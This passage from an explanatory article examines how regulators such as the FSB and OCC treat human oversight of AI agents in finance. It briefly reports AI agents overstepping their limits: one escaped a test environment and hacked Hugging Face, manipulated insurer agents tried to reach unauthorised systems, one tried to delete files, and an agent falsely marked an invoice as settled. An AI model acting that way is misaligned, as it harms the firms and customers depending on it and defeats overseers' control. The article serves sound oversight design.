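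The draft also suggests investigating reviewers who consistently approve an agent's recommendations, in case they are rubber-stamping. It suggests looking at frequent overrides too, because they may mean that the agent is at fault. A long run of approvals doesn't prove rubber-stamping, though. If 0.2% of payments are wrong, a reviewer who never misses an error still has a 37% chance of approving 500 in a row, which is the chance that all 500 are correct. For 5,000 payments the chance falls to about 1 in 22,000, so an unbroken run of approvals would be strong evidence that the reviewer is missing errors. But at five minutes each, one person needs more than ten weeks to review 5,000 payments. The firm could find out much sooner by planting errors and checking whether the reviewer catches them.

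The FSB calls oversight meaningful if people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the number of cases cleared loses money by stopping to phone a supplier. The draft suggests performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions. A firm could count the planted errors each reviewer catches and the good payments each one delays. Counting rejections would reward reviewers for rejecting good payments.

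The suggested records are extensive and may include the agent's reasoning for each decision it makes alone, the data and tools it used, the outcome, and the agent's assessment of whether it succeeded. This self-assessment is an unusual thing to record but could be valuable. If the agent marks an invoice as settled when the bank has rejected the payment, the firm learns that the agent doesn't check its results. The recorded reasoning is weaker evidence, because models' explanations often omit what influenced their decisions.

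### What changed in October

The FSB took comments until 22 July and published its final report on 15 October. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the 12 practices remain voluntary and firms can adapt them to their size and risks. The main changes concern agents. CNA reports that the FSB now considers more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses and wants clear, risk-based triggers for approval. Officials had grown more worried by October, partly because an OpenAI agent had escaped a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

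A value limit can trigger approval, but many harmful actions involve no payment. In one of the FSB's case studies, a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to reach systems the agents had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. A rule about payments above $50,000 would not have stopped either attempt. The insurer would need triggers based on the kind of action, such as requiring a person to approve every deletion, and hard blocks on systems the agents have no reason to use.

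The FSB also removed a draft line about adapting human resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The final report instead warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes another warning that an agent's actions and capabilities can change over time, especially when it gains new tools or receives new prompts.

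Removing the line was probably wise, although comparing agents with staff is useful in some ways. BNY gives each agent its own login and a human manager, which makes it easier to trace what the agent did. But the comparison misleads when a firm is deciding how far to trust an agent. A year of handling small payments well is some reason to raise an employee's limit, but it is weaker evidence of how an agent will perform next month if its supplier is about to replace the model.

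New tools have a similar effect. Suppose the insurer lets its invoice agent edit supplier records. The $50,000 mandate made sense while the agent could pay only into accounts that someone else had entered. Now it can change an account number and then send $48,000 to the new account. The insurer should withdraw one of the two powers, or at least require approval for every payment to an account the agent has edited.

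### The case for flexibility

The FSB's approach leaves most of the choices to firms. JPMorganChase said it was strongly aligned with the approach, and the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) said its members appreciated the FSB's leadership.

A single dollar threshold for all firms would work badly. If a regulator required a person to approve every payment above $10,000, a small insurer might review a few payments a day, while a large bank's treasury desk would have to review almost all of its payments. The rule would also miss an agent that sent 50 wrong payments of $9,000. It would treat a transfer between a bank's own accounts, which the bank can reverse in minutes, the same as an instant payment of the same size to a stranger.

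Letting firms set their own approval thresholds also has drawbacks. A firm saves all the money it would have spent on the reviews it drops, but its customers bear some of the losses. An examiner can check a fixed number in minutes, whereas a dispute over whether a firm's controls were "proportionate" may take months. A reasonable compromise is to let firms choose the threshold but require them to record their reasons and revisit the choice when the agent's error rate or powers change.

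### Why the April guidance left agents out

For much of 2026, the guidance American banks would normally have used did not cover agents. That guidance concerns model risk management, which banks use to guard against losses from models that are wrong or that staff misuse. Banks test a model before relying on it, have independent people check the work, and monitor the results. On 17 April the OCC and the Federal Reserve replaced their main guidance on model risk management, which dated from 2011.

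The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", as quoted in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. A conventional credit model normally gives the same score for the same application until somebody changes it, so earlier tests remain informative, but an agent's behaviour can change with its prompt, its tools or a supplier's update. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that the OCC later said testing such systems at a single point in time may not be enough.

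The exclusion left bankers to work out the risks of agents for themselves, as the American Banker opinion piece complains. The OCC withdrew older documents at the same time, including a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models and a 2021 statement on models banks use against money laundering. In its April bulletin, the OCC (2026) said the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including agents.

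The split can occur within a single loan application. In the earlier example, a lender's agent took the wrong start date for a job from the applicant's payslips. If a conventional model then calculated the score, the April guidance would cover that model but not the agent. Testers might find nothing wrong with the model, because it gave the right score for the facts it received. The lender therefore has to test the agent and the model together, even though they fall under different texts.

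### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November the OCC issued a framework to help its examiners assess how banks use AI in ordinary business. Its title, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), follows the federal government's new term for all AI. The framework is mainly about generative AI and agents, since the April guidance still covers conventional models. It has six parts, which the OCC calls pillars. The last column applies each one to a bank's payment agent:

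| Pillar | What the examiner considers | A payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the system may take | Which accounts it can pay from, and when it must stop for a person |
| Risk | What happens if an action is wrong | Whether the bank could recover the money |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Approval before payment, and limits on the agent's access |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | A named owner who receives reports of incidents |
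| Resilience | How the bank contains a failure and keeps working | A way to stop the agent, and staff who can pay by hand |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | New tests after each model update |

The framework also sorts uses of AI into four illustrative tiers. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) explains that Tier 4, the lowest, covers uses that a person controls and that expose no customer or financial data. Tier 1 covers systems that have significant autonomy and could affect customers or money. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the OCC's examples include real-time credit decisions in Tier 1, and AI-assisted underwriting and messages that an agent sends to customers in Tier 2.

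A use can belong in a high risk tier even if the technology is simple. The OCC points out that a basic rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. Other factors include whether the bank can reverse the action, how sensitive the data is and whether anyone can trace the result to a reason. If the bank refuses a loan, that reason must be good enough for the notice that US law requires.

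Tier 1 does not automatically require a person to approve each action. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* says that the framework attaches no fixed controls to any tier and prescribes no scoring formula, though it suggests tighter limits on autonomy, more substantive human oversight and more rigorous testing for riskier uses. A bank could hardly make credit decisions in real time if a loan officer had to confirm each one, so much of the protection for that use has to come from limits, tests and monitoring.

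The tiers could also encourage banks to add human approval just to lower their risk rating, because a bank can base its risk classification partly on the degree of human oversight. If it adds a loan officer who confirms every decision, it might argue that its system has moved from real-time credit decisions in Tier 1 to AI-assisted underwriting in Tier 2. But if the officer confirms each refusal in 12 seconds, the lower rating doesn't reflect any reduction in risk. ESMA avoided this problem in trading by keeping firms under the algorithmic trading rules even when a person clicks to approve. An OCC examiner would have to look at what the officer does.

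The examiner can test for that with the framework's three conditions for meaningful oversight in higher-consequence uses, which Steptoe lists as enough information, authority, and a practical ability to intervene. Suppose an agent releases payments that a bank has held for suspected fraud, and a human monitor receives an alert for each release. The alert contains the whole file, and the monitor has authority to stop any payment. But if the money leaves two seconds after the alert, the monitor has no practical ability to intervene. Delaying each release by ten minutes might fix this, but not if one monitor receives 200 alerts in that time.

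The OCC also wants monitoring to cover rare events that could cause material harm, as well as average performance. An agent that handles 100,000 payments with 99.99% accuracy makes ten mistakes. The accuracy figure is the same whether all ten are late payments of $80 or one is a $30 million payment to the wrong company.

If an agent makes a mistake that reaches customers, the framework suggests that the bank identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each and have somebody independent confirm that it has put things right. This depends heavily on the audit log. Suppose an agent quotes the wrong late fee to 3,000 customers over two weeks. The bank can find all of them if it logged each message with the agent's version, but if it kept only a sample, it would have to guess or wait for complaints from customers who may not know they were misled.

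Some failures may start outside the bank. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank's resilience plans may also address external agents that use its channels, such as a customer's assistant that logs in to make transfers. The bank can't switch off these agents, but it can block their logins or lower their payment limits.

None of this creates a new duty. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks are not expected to use the framework to assess themselves, and that examiners should adapt their work to each bank's size and risk. Several law firms nevertheless advise banks to study it, which is sensible because a bank can usually prepare better if it knows what the examiner will be reading. But it would be a mistake to complete the 16 topics under the six pillars as a checklist for every chatbot, because a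 small bank that uses AI to proofread memos, for example, would gain little from documenting that use under all six pillars.

### Is a person in the loop an adequate control?

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has been blunter than the OCC. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes it as saying in September that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough for meaningful involvement. The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form a view uninfluenced by the machine's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need permission and practical power to act in the time available.

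Nobody in this debate defends rubber-stamping, but people disagree about whether firms should try to improve individual approvals or put most of their effort into controlling the whole process.

Supporters of process control can argue that reviewing every action would take too many people. If an agent closes 20,000 alerts a day and a proper review takes five minutes, a bank would need more than 200 full-time reviewers. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* interprets the FSB's June draft as shaped by the limits of human review at scale. The draft says that firms may need AI to help monitor other AI as they add more uses, though people and institutions remain accountable. Some British banks and insurers made a similar argument at the Bank of England's roundtables.

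Some errors are also invisible in a single case. Suppose a lender's agent refuses 30% of men and 36% of women with similar finances. Each refusal may look defensible to the officer who reads it, because the difference appears only across thousands of decisions. The officer can only correct one file, but the person who runs the process can compare decisions and change the system. The FCA's view that senior managers should be personally responsible for AI systems is consistent with this, because it puts responsibility on someone with the power to fix the cause.

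Process control also has to account for the monitor's mistakes. An AI monitor built on the same model as the agent may misread a forged invoice in the same way. A bank should test the monitor with planted errors, as it would test a human reviewer, and measure how often the monitor and the agent are wrong about the same case.

Approvals may also become less effective over time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current agents are designed in ways that hinder oversight, and that long use of AI erodes the skills an overseer needs. The FSB's final report also lists workforce deskilling among the risks. If reviewers lose skill, one who catches 60% of errors this year might catch 40% in three years. The expected saving from reviewing the $50,000 transfer in the earlier example would then drop from $60 to $40. That is still more than the $15 cost,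 but a bank that measured the catch rate only once would not notice the decline.

Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to support overseers' judgement through better design and working practices, and do not conclude that firms should remove the overseers. Their position paper doesn't test how well the measures it proposes work. As a simple measure, a bank could try having reviewers work through one case in ten from the original documents before they see the agent's proposal. This would keep reviewers in practice and give the bank an independent answer to compare with the agent's.

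The case for human approval at specific steps is strongest when a mistake is costly and hard to undo. Tests and monitoring measure average performance, and a low average error rate does little to help a bank that has just sent $240,000 to a fraudster. A person can also check information outside the system, by phoning the supplier or, like the child-abuse hotline staff, consulting other records.

Human review may also be more useful early in a process than at the end. The European Banking Authority official who spoke in May wanted checks at several points in a credit assessment. In the misread payslips case, an officer who compared the agent's extracted facts with the documents would have seen the wrong start date before the model calculated a score. At the end, the officer sees a score of 0.46 and a summary that agrees with it. If comparing the facts takes three minutes, checking 3,000 refused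 applications a month takes 150 hours, compared with 1,000 hours for full reviews.

Several checkpoints can easily become several approvals given without real review. Three officers who read the same summary at three stages would repeat the Revlon mistake. Each checkpoint needs its own evidence and its own question, such as whether the facts match the documents, whether the applicant can afford the loan, or whether the refusal letter gives the real reason.

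Firms can settle much of the dispute by asking whether one person, looking at one case, could see the error in time to stop the harm. A reviewer can often spot a forged invoice, so approval is worth having there, but can't see a small bias across thousands of loans, where more approvals would mainly add delay. Pan's list in The Business Times of cases that may deserve human judgement includes a suspected fraud, a large transfer to a new counterparty and a rejected loan. The rejected loan is the hardest of these because it costs the bank little but may matter a great deal to the applicant, and the reviewer may have no more information than the model used. Review is useful in such a case only if the officer can do more than confirm the score, for example by asking for another document.

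### What is binding and what is guidance

Most of the new texts on agents are advice. The binding rules are usually older and narrower, and they put a person at a particular point in a process:

| Text | Status | What it asks of people |
|---|---|---|
| FSB's sound practices | Voluntary | Approval at triggers the firm chooses |
| OCC's framework | Resource for examiners | Oversight that fits the consequences |
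| GDPR, Article 22 | Binding | A person makes the decision, unless an exception allows automation |
| EU Regulation 2017/589 on algorithmic trading | Binding | A designated person authorises each launch and each override of a blocked order |
| FINRA's rule on retail communications | Binding, with changes proposed | A principal approves most of them before use |
| EU AI Act, for credit scoring | Law, applying from December 2027 | People can understand, override and stop the system |

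In Singapore, SAFR is voluntary, but the regulator expects firms to have the controls in its AI guidelines, including human oversight, in place by October 2028.

A firm can therefore follow all the new guidance and still break an older rule. If a European bank lets its credit agent refuse loans below €5,000 without human approval, that threshold might satisfy the FSB's call for risk-based triggers. But Article 22 has no minimum amount, and the Dun & Bradstreet case concerned a phone contract worth €10 a month. The bank would need to rely on one of the article's exceptions and provide the safeguards that come with it.

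A US bank could ignore the OCC's framework without breaking any rule and still face action if weak controls let its AI agent cause losses. The OCC can act against unsafe or unsound banking practices under powers that long predate AI agents.

Regulators penalised Citigroup and Knight Capital for missing limits, poor monitoring and controls that did not stop bad orders. Neither case involved an AI agent, but regulators could make the same objections to a firm whose agent placed the order. A reviewer's signature would be a weak defence if the reviewer could not have seen the error.
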